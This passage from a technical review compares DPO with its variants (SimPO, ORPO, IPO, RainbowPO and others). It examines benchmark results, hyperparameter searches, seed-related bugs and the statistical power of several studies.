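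They also multiplied the log-odds by a beta, which makes ORPO's preference term $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[o(y_w)-o(y_l)]\big)$. The original loss has a beta of 1. Tuning beta on Llama 3.1 8B, with the learning rate held at its best value for a beta of 1, added 3.5 points to ORPO's LC win rate and 8.3 to ASFT's. Picking the best of six equally good betas would gain about 1.5 points by luck, so ORPO's improvement is less certain than ASFT's.

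After both changes, ORPO resembles SimPO more than its original design. *RainbowPO* proves that ORPO's preference term is approximately SimPO's difference in per-token log-probabilities multiplied by $1/(1-p(y_l))$. In the example pair from the SimPO section, the better response starts with a lead of 0.30 per token and the factor is 1.5, so the approximation gives 0.45. The actual difference in log-odds is 0.49. The revised ORPO is therefore almost SimPO without a margin, which makes similar scores for the two less surprising.

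### What remains of the differences on Llama 3.1 8B

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each of eight losses: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. The last three use DPO's reward but score the two responses separately. The number of combinations below is calculated from the ranges they list.

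| Loss | Combinations | Best beta | Best learning rate | LC | LC, mean of best three settings | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | – | 10.3 | – | 2.6 |
| DPO | 18 | 0.003 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 18 | 0.001 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 7 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 24 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 0.003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
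| NCA | 36 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 24 | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO score within 1.4 points of each other on the LC win rate. Judging by the errors of the raw win rate, a difference of less than about 3.5 points could plausibly be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Chance could also explain SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, but only barely. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that after tuning, all the methods perform about as well as DPO or worse. This slightly overstates DPO's results, since it has the lowest score of these four on both benchmarks, but none of its deficits is statistically clear.

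Neither DPO nor SimPO had an ideal search. SimPO was tried with only one learning rate and one ratio of gamma to beta, both taken from Meng and colleagues. DPO had 18 tries and SimPO had 7, so DPO could expect to gain about 0.6 points more by luck. But DPO's best learning rate was the highest in the grid. The team left out the lowest rate for DPO because DPO's scores got worse as the rate fell, which is equally a reason to try a higher one.

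Meng and colleagues found that SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on Llama-3-Base. In the re-run by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which used the slightly newer Llama 3.1, the lead was 0.8 points. DPO's beta may explain part of the change, because the best value in the re-run was 0.003 and the lowest Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01. Beta limits how far a model can move, and the learning rate sets how far it gets in one epoch, so Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted scores against the learning rate divided by beta. For each loss, the curves for the 3B and 8B Llama models were similar. DPO's best ratio on the 8B model was 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, while the highest in Meng and colleagues' grid was 10⁻⁴, so their search may have missed DPO's best region on Llama.

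The same argument leads to a different conclusion for Mistral-7B. DPO did best there with a beta of 0.005 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, a ratio of 6 × 10⁻⁵, which Meng and colleagues' grid did cover. Yet SimPO's 6.4-point lead in the Mistral-Base setting also disappears. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all have LC win rates between 22.5 and 24.5, with IPO the highest and SimPO at 23.1. The SFT model and the decoding temperature differ from those in the SimPO paper, and either could explain the change. The scores are further apart on Arena-Hard, where SimPO gets 22.3 and IPO 15.9, a gap far outside the noise.

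Using the same SFT stage for every method can still favour some losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of UltraChat data for Llama 3.1 8B. With 10% of the dialogues, every loss reached at least 95% of its score with the full dataset. But with only 3%, DPO and IPO were ahead, and SimPO and ORPO fell behind even ASFT. A comparison that starts from a weak SFT model would therefore favour losses with a reference model.

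### Comparing two responses or scoring each one alone

The clearest difference in the table is between the first four losses and the last four. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise and use separate terms to raise the better response's score and lower the worse one's.

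The example pair from the first section shows what this changes. The pointwise column uses the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(y_w)) - \log\sigma(-\beta\Delta(y_l))$, which has ASFT's form and DPO's reward, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Change in log-probability, better response | Change, worse response | Pairwise loss (DPO) | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −15 | 0.127 | 0.675 |
| −5 | −25 | 0.127 | 1.053 |

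Both responses are 10 units less likely in the second row than in the first. DPO's loss stays the same, while the pointwise loss rises. Although pointwise losses penalize this drop, they produce models that score lower than DPO's.

ORPO and ASFT give the cleanest comparison on UltraFeedback, because they use the same log-odds and differ only in that ORPO subtracts one from the other. ORPO leads by 7.4 points on the LC win rate. The smallest gap between the groups, 3.6 points between DPO and NCA, barely exceeds the noise. It is stronger evidence that all four pairwise methods rank above the other four. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods take the top places, so if the type of loss made no difference, this result would have a 1 in 70 chance (p = 0.014). The same split appears on the LC and raw win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, although these are four measurements of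 the same eight models. It also appears on Mistral-7B, on all three scores that the team reports for it.

Cal-DPO, one of the four pointwise losses, is not strictly pointwise because it also includes a pairwise term. Its two squared terms pull the better response's reward toward $1/(2\beta)$ and the worse response's reward toward $-1/(2\beta)$. At the chosen beta of 0.0003, these targets are about ±1,667, so the squared terms far outweigh the pairwise term and the loss is pointwise in practice.

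Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt bias. A model may score all responses to one prompt higher than all responses to another. Pairwise losses don't push the model to change this, because moving both scores in a pair by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Such shifts do change pointwise losses, and in the team's view the model then uses capacity on them that it could have used to rank difficult pairs. A very weak model ranks difficult pairs badly with either type of loss, and a strong model on an easy task has enough capacity for both the shifts and the ranking, so the gap should appear only between these extremes.

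A toy experiment is consistent with this account. The team trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial scores, 1,000 times for each configuration. When they added a bias to some prompts, the pairwise losses performed better at three units, but the gap disappeared above four. Without the bias, there was no gap at any size.

This explanation is harder to test on language models, because any model that shows no gap can be called too weak or too strong. On the small Llama 3.2 3B, all eight losses lie within 1.1 points on the LC win rate, which Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. But the pairwise losses still take the top four places on Arena-Hard and the raw win rate. The same model also learned to summarize Reddit posts, which is an easier task. Seven of the eight losses won over 90% of comparisons on it, and a pointwise loss, APO-Zero,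 came first. The gap on the larger models is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

### Which components helped in RainbowPO

The RainbowPO team sorted the changes in more than ten DPO variants into seven components. Three of them are length normalization, a margin like SimPO's, and an SFT term like the one in ORPO and CPO. The other four are:

- The link function turns the gap between the responses into a loss. DPO uses $-\log\sigma$, and the team tried IPO's square instead.
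- Reference mixing blends DPO's reference model with SimPO's margin.
- Contextual scaling multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on how uncertain the reference model is about the tokens of the two responses.
- Rejection sampling changes the data. It draws a random subset of many responses, favouring those with high rewards, and forms the pair from the best and worst of the subset.

Reference mixing was the team's own idea and came from rewriting SimPO. Suppose a reference model already gave the better response the same fixed lead per token in every pair. Length-normalized DPO with that reference model is exactly SimPO, and the fixed lead is SimPO's margin. No real model has this property, but the formula allows anything in between. With $a$ for a log-probability per token, the mixed loss is

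$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)] - \alpha\beta\,[a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)] - (1-\alpha)\gamma\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is SimPO, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is DPO with length normalization. The best value in the experiments was 0.25.

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by ArmoRM, so the setup resembles version 0.2 of SimPO's Llama-3-Instruct setting. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B as judges. The LC columns below show changes in points under GPT-4 Turbo. The averages combine the changes in the LC and raw win rates under both judges.

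| Component | Added to DPO, LC | Added to DPO, average | Added to length-normalized DPO, LC | Added to length-normalized DPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.4 | +1.8 | – | – |
| Reference mixing | −1.7 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling | +1.0 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Margin | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| IPO's link function | −2.4 | −1.7 | not tested | not tested |
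| SFT term | not tested | not tested | −4.4 | −2.3 |

(For the link function, the paper prints an average of −1.2, but its four changes average −1.7.)

Each raw win rate has a standard error of almost 1.5 points, so a change would have to exceed about 4 points to stand out from the noise. Only the drop associated with the SFT term is that large. The team says that reference mixing and contextual scaling help even when added to DPO alone, but only the judgments from Llama-3-70B support this. Both lower the score when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

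Length normalization looks like the most useful component, but its gain is also uncertain. The paper says that this step searched over beta only, with the learning rate fixed, but its list of final settings gives a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for plain DPO and 10⁻⁶ for the length-normalized version. The plain DPO run in this table also has an LC win rate of 41.9%, while another DPO run in the paper, with further adjusted settings, reached 43.7%. Compared with that run, length normalization adds only 0.6 points to the LC win rate and lowers the raw win rate by 1.6 points.

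The components did much better combined than individually. Adding them in turn to DPO raised the LC win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% with length normalization, 47.5% with reference mixing, 48.5% with a different warm-up (the early phase when the learning rate climbs to its peak) and 51.7% with contextual scaling. This final loss is RainbowPO. The team then removed components one at a time.

| Loss | LC, GPT-4 Turbo | LC, Llama-3-70B |
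|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 51.7 | 63.9 |
| Without reference mixing | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Without contextual scaling | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| Without length normalization | 45.7 | 57.4 |

Both judges agree that length normalization matters most, and its removal costs 6 points or more. Reference mixing matters little by this test, although it had seemed to add 3.2 points on the way up. The order in which one adds components therefore affects how much credit each receives. (Anyone comparing versions of the paper will find other figures for the loss without contextual scaling in the first version of *RainbowPO*, where that row contains SimPO's scores.)

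RainbowPO scores 8.0 points higher than the team's best DPO run and 3.3 higher than its best SimPO run, though the lead over SimPO is within the noise. The search also favoured the later losses, because each new component added constants to tune on top of settings that had already done well. The team acknowledges that the result is limited to one model and one benchmark.

The same experiments show how much training length affects comparisons with DPO. After one epoch, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points on the LC win rate (48.0% to 38.0%). With three epochs and further tuning of both losses, DPO gained 5.7 points and SimPO only 0.4, so the lead fell to 4.8. On the raw win rate, it fell from 3.8 points to 0.6. Meng and colleagues trained every method for one epoch, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage in their Instruct settings. But their DPO model reached 48.2% after one epoch on the same kind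 of data, more than the RainbowPO team's best DPO run, so DPO can get strong results without longer training.

### Is length-normalized DPO still DPO?

Adding length normalization to DPO leaves the reference model, pairwise comparison and link function unchanged and takes one extra division in the code. Many people would call the result DPO with an optional setting turned on.

Dividing each reward by the length of its response breaks DPO's derivation, in which $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. After the division, the two terms differ whenever the lengths do, so they no longer cancel. Training then no longer aims at the exact solution of the RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues started.

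Whether length-normalized DPO still counts as DPO also affects what a result proves. ORPO and SimPO, both later than DPO, already divided by length. If length-normalized DPO catches up with SimPO, then SimPO's other changes were unnecessary, but the variants had still added something that plain DPO lacked. RainbowPO rewrites SimPO in a form that could even be called DPO with length normalization and an unusual reference model. Under a definition that wide, SimPO is itself a kind of DPO, so there would be no point in asking whether DPO matches it.

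### Three claims about DPO and its successors

People sometimes cite these studies as evidence that DPO, with its original loss and good settings, matches its successors. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results support this on Llama 3.1 8B, where IPO, SimPO and ORPO have no clear lead over DPO, and on Mistral-7B when measured by LC win rate. Their results also support it in mathematics, where no language model acts as judge. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on pairs of mathematical solutions, DPO had the highest average of the eight losses, at 30.2% and 32.8%. SimPO was about 1.3 points behind on both models, although its grid allowed up to 264 combinations on the smaller model and more on the larger one, compared with 24 for DPO. The main evidence against the claim comes from self-generated pairs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the RainbowPO team's best SimPO run beat its best DPO run by 4.8 LC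 points, slightly more than chance variation in the prompts would explain, and Meng and colleagues found a similar lead. Gorbatovski and colleagues used only fixed pairs, so their results don't show whether better tuning would close that gap.

The best support for the claim that DPO needs one borrowed component, length normalization, comes from Meng and colleagues' own test on Mistral-Base, where length-normalized DPO came within half a point of SimPO. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change made DPO worse. In the RainbowPO results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, length-normalized DPO is 4.1 points behind SimPO on LC win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but 0.5 points ahead with Llama-3-70B. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test length-normalized DPO, so their study cannot support the claim.

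The results in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* only partly support the broadest claim, suggested by its title, that all methods converge once the SFT stage, beta and learning rate are matched. All methods converge only on Llama 3.2 3B, and there only on some of the scores. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, the pairwise losses converge, but the pointwise losses still trail them after tuning. ORPO joined the pairwise group only after Gorbatovski and colleagues removed one of its terms and added a constant. They left out CPO, R-DPO and KTO. KTO would have been a useful test, because it scores each response alone and trailed DPO in all four of SimPO's settings.

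Chance and selection limit the evidence for all of these claims. Both teams chose their settings by AlpacaEval 2 scores and then reported scores on the same benchmark. Arena-Hard and the second judge give some protection against settings that only suit GPT-4 Turbo on those prompts. Neither team reports repeated training runs with different seeds on UltraFeedback, although a later study of 20 DPO variants does so on other data. Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest by averaging over the best three settings, and their results show that a single best run can mislead. ORPO's best run has the highest LC win rate of the eight losses, but its average is half a point below DPO's.

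## Repeated-seed and broader tests of DPO against its variants

Almost all the comparisons on UltraFeedback train each method only once. In a study published in March 2026, Li trained a small model five times each with DPO and 19 variants, on school mathematics instead of chat. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

### Twenty losses on GSM8K

The starting model was Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Li evaluated the trained models on the 1,319 test problems, which can be scored without a judge because each has one correct numerical answer.

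Li did not tune any of the methods. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all used a beta of 0.1. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, and argues that most practitioners use defaults and that tuning 20 losses would take too many runs. Training was also short. The listed configuration implies 400 pairs per epoch and eight per update, so three epochs come to 150 updates, compared with about 500 in SimPO's protocol.

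The table shows ten of the 20 methods. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variant and DPO were equally good.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.22 |
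| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.17 |
| β-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

DPO ranks twelfth of the 20 losses. Li finds no family of losses that does consistently well, and notes that losses without a reference model rank both first and last. An SFT term may explain that split, since ORPO and CPO have one and AlphaPO and SimPO don't. Plain SFT on the correct solutions was the best offline method at this model size, at 54.4%, so a loss that includes some SFT has an advantage here.

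### What five runs per method can detect

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if all the losses performed equally well. Li therefore divided 0.05 by 19 and accepted only p-values below 0.0026. This stricter threshold makes false positives less likely, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

If a variant's scores vary as much as DPO's, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of $2.27\sqrt{1/5+1/5} = 1.44$ points. At a threshold of 0.0026, a t-test with this few runs requires a difference of about 4.3 standard errors:

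$$4.3 \times 1.44 \approx 6.2 \text{ points}.$$

A variant that is truly 6.2 points better would pass only about half the time. It would have to be nearly 8 points better to have an 80% chance. ORPO's scores hardly varied between runs, but DPO's varied more, so ORPO would still have needed a lead of just over 6 points.

Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one point, but with the spread in Li's table, the chance is below 1%. Reaching 80% would take about 150 runs per method. Li's 100 runs took only about 30 GPU-hours, so running all 20 methods that many times would take about 900 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at the price Li assumes.

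The lack of a significant winner does not rule out useful gains. After the correction for 19 comparisons, the plausible range for ORPO's advantage over DPO runs from −2 to +10 points. Li nevertheless concludes that changing the loss yields negligible gains, and puts the effect at about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. The one-point figure seems to come from an earlier set of runs, where the gap between DPO, IPO and KTO was 1.2 points. When Li repeated those runs with different seeds, the gap grew to 3.2 points, and IPO beat DPO with each of the three seeds.

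Testing all the losses together gives a clearer answer than comparing each one with DPO. Excluding SimPO and AlphaPO, the variance between the averages of the other 18 methods is 5.8, compared with about 1.1 expected from chance alone. The probability of a ratio this large arising by chance is well below 0.001, so the losses do seem to differ at these settings, typically by about two points above or below an average close to DPO's. The study can't show which of them beat DPO or whether better settings would remove the differences.

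These calculations all assume that the five runs were independent, which is doubtful. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which Li traces to the bug that made the software ignore the seed. Yet every method's test scores vary between runs, and Li doesn't explain how identical training could produce different scores. In the three DPO runs made after the bug was fixed, the standard deviation was only about 0.75 points (Li reports 0.61, dividing by the number of runs instead of one fewer). If all the methods varied that little, five runs of each would be enough to detect a gain of about 2 points.

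Repeated runs scored on AlpacaEval 2 are rare, but *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) includes a small set. The paper introduces SamPO, a DPO variant that compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two responses. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an iterative version of SamPO on three seeds gave LC win rates of 35.1%, 34.4% and 34.0%. The standard deviation is about 0.6 points, less than the one point assumed for illustration in earlier sections. With only three runs, though, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 points.

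### Why SimPO came last

SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is far too large to be due to chance, but Li ran it with unusual settings, a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5. Meng and colleagues searched betas of 2.0 to 2.5 and later used 10, while Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a beta of 1.0 to 1.5 with a gamma of about 1.2. A beta of 0.1 is normal for DPO but has a much weaker effect in SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

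SimPO's target lead per token, gamma divided by beta, is 5 in Li's runs and 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base setting. A lead of 5 requires the better response's tokens to be about 150 times as probable as the worse one's, while a lead of 0.8 requires them to be 2.2 times as probable. The table shows how strongly a pair influences training as the better response's lead grows.

| Per-token lead of the better response | Weight with Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base settings | Weight with Li's settings |
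|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |

With SimPO's usual settings, a preference pair stops affecting the model once the model has clearly learned it. Under Li's settings, every pair continues to affect the model almost as strongly as at the start, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts. The SamPO paper had already reported that SimPO's performance collapses with a beta of 0.1 and three epochs, the settings Li used.

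A better beta might not have eliminated the whole gap. The SamPO team trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with SimPO for one epoch at a beta of 2.5, and it scored 29.6% on GSM8K, compared with 43.4% for DPO and 40.6% for the model before either method was applied. Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.8%, compared with 15.0% for DPO. However, the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the top of Meng and colleagues' range, and high rates can damage SimPO's mathematics scores. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the team used a lower rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO had a higher average than DPO over five benchmarks with fixed answers.

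The same team found that SimPO's rank also depends on the task. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on two human preference datasets, and GPT-4 compared each result with the SFT model. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, SimPO won 78.9% of comparisons and DPO won 74.5%. On summaries of Reddit posts, SimPO won 33.3% and DPO won 61.0%. SimPO's outputs were very short on both tasks. In the dialogues they averaged 15 tokens, versus 250 for DPO, and one reply that should have offered to send some links was just "Sure!". DPO used a different beta for each task, while SimPO kept the same constants, so tuning may account for part of this difference too.

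Li's result is good evidence that SimPO can fail badly with DPO's default beta. It doesn't contradict SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, which Meng and colleagues measured on models about five times as large, using chat data and tuned constants.

### Rankings that change with model size

Li also trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K with a smaller set of methods. In the accuracies below, a correct answer counts only if it has the expected format, except in the last column, which also counts correct numbers in other formats ("flexible extraction").

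| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, which Li calls a complete ranking inversion. But its lead over DPO at 7B is only 2.0 points. With 1,319 test problems, two independent scores near 85% would have to differ by about 2.7 points to be statistically significant. Li trained each 7B model twice, but before fixing the seed bug, so the second run only duplicated the first.

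SimPO's lead also depends on the format rule. With flexible extraction, SimPO falls 4 points behind DPO and below IPO and KTO, so its first place has more to do with answer format than with how often it solves the problem. Li agrees that format contributes to the reversal. DPO overtakes SFT at 7B under both rules.

Format also explains the strange results at 3B. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% with flexible extraction but only 10.7% under the strict rule. SFT and DPO lowered the flexible score to 44.3% and 42.9%, respectively, but both raised the strict score.

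The sizes also differ in training method, since Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which limits how much the model can change. To test whether this caused the reversal, Li also used LoRA at 3B, where it made almost no difference. Li's hardware could not handle full training at 7B, so the same comparison is missing at that size. LoRA might matter more there, particularly for SimPO, which has no reference model to keep it close to its starting point.

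Models trained with different losses score almost the same on tests other than GSM8K. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Li's 1.5B models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. SimPO came second, slightly ahead of DPO, so the SimPO model was not worse at mathematics in general even though it trailed DPO by more than 10 points on GSM8K.

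### The comparison with GANs

Li compares the result with earlier research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. After GANs were invented in 2014, researchers proposed many new losses and usually reported improvements. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN losses with the same network architecture on four image datasets. Most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the loss from the original GAN paper. In Li's view, researchers working on DPO variants are repeating the mistake of focusing on the loss, where there is least to gain.

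The most important difference between the two studies, though, is hyperparameter tuning. Lucic and colleagues tuned every loss on every dataset, while Li used one setting per loss. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most losses can reach similar scores given enough tuning and restarts. They also found that the ranking depended on how many settings they tried for each loss, so they recommend reporting the whole distribution of results instead of the best one. Their experiments took almost seven GPU-years, compared with about 235 GPU-hours for Li's. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately, so their study is a closer parallel to the GAN work.

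### Averages over many benchmarks

Two teams with members at the Allen Institute for AI, neither trying to promote a new loss, have compared DPO and SimPO on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following as well as chat.

*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of chat models built from Llama 3.1. To choose a loss, the team trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with each of DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO.

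| Loss | Learning rate | Beta | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, gamma 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, gamma 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
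| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model, and the team used it for the final models. The result supports adding length normalization, the one component DPO could borrow from SimPO, in practice. It is a weak comparison of the losses, however, because the team ran length-normalized DPO six times, SimPO twice and plain DPO only once, with Zephyr's old settings. The winning run was also the only one trained for one epoch. It scored 3.9 points higher than a three-epoch run with the same loss, beta and learning rate, which is more than its 2.1-point lead over plain DPO. The team did not try plain DPO for one epoch. At three epochs and the same learning rate, the best length-normalized run scored only half a point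 higher than plain DPO.

Meng and colleagues had chosen SimPO's two pairs of constants for Llama-3-Base and for version 0.2 of Llama-3-Instruct. Both pairs lowered the average score to well below the SFT model's. The *Tulu 3* experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model show how risky it is to reuse settings chosen for a different model or dataset. Increasing the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average by 1.6 points on one mixture of preference data and lowered it by 3.2 on another.

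Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a proper hyperparameter search for SimPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They wanted to show that a model can learn from pairs of responses from weaker models, as long as one response is better than the other. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B to prefer responses from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters over those from one with 1.5 billion, without using a judge to rate the responses.

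For SimPO, they varied three things:

- the number of pairs: 100,000 or 200,000;
- the learning rate: 5 × 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁸, 1 × 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁷;
- beta and gamma together: 10 and 3, 5 and 1.5, 2.5 and 1.25, or 2 and 1.

The full grid has 32 combinations. Geng and colleagues tuned DPO's settings following *Tulu 3*. If they also used that paper's loss, their "DPO" is the length-normalized version.

| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other 10 | GSM8K |
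|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.2 | 12.2 | 61.7 | 76.0 |
| DPO | 63.4 | 36.1 | 66.1 | 83.4 |
| SimPO | 62.4 | 28.4 | 65.8 | 81.8 |

SimPO's average score is one point below DPO's, mostly because DPO leads by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark where SimPO's results first drew attention. On the other ten benchmarks, DPO leads by an average of 0.3 points, and SimPO is ahead on four. SimPO also raised the GSM8K score by almost 6 points, so its loss function does not always reduce mathematical performance.

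The training data may explain the reversal on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues thought that length normalization helps when the better responses are mostly longer. In these pairs the better responses are shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), partly because the smaller model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The learning rates may also have lowered SimPO's score, since the highest rate in the grid is the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried. Geng and colleagues chose this dataset for the SimPO test because DPO had scored best with it. DPO averaged 59.3 with the weakest of their three datasets, so the choice of pairs changed DPO's score four times as much as switching to SimPO did.
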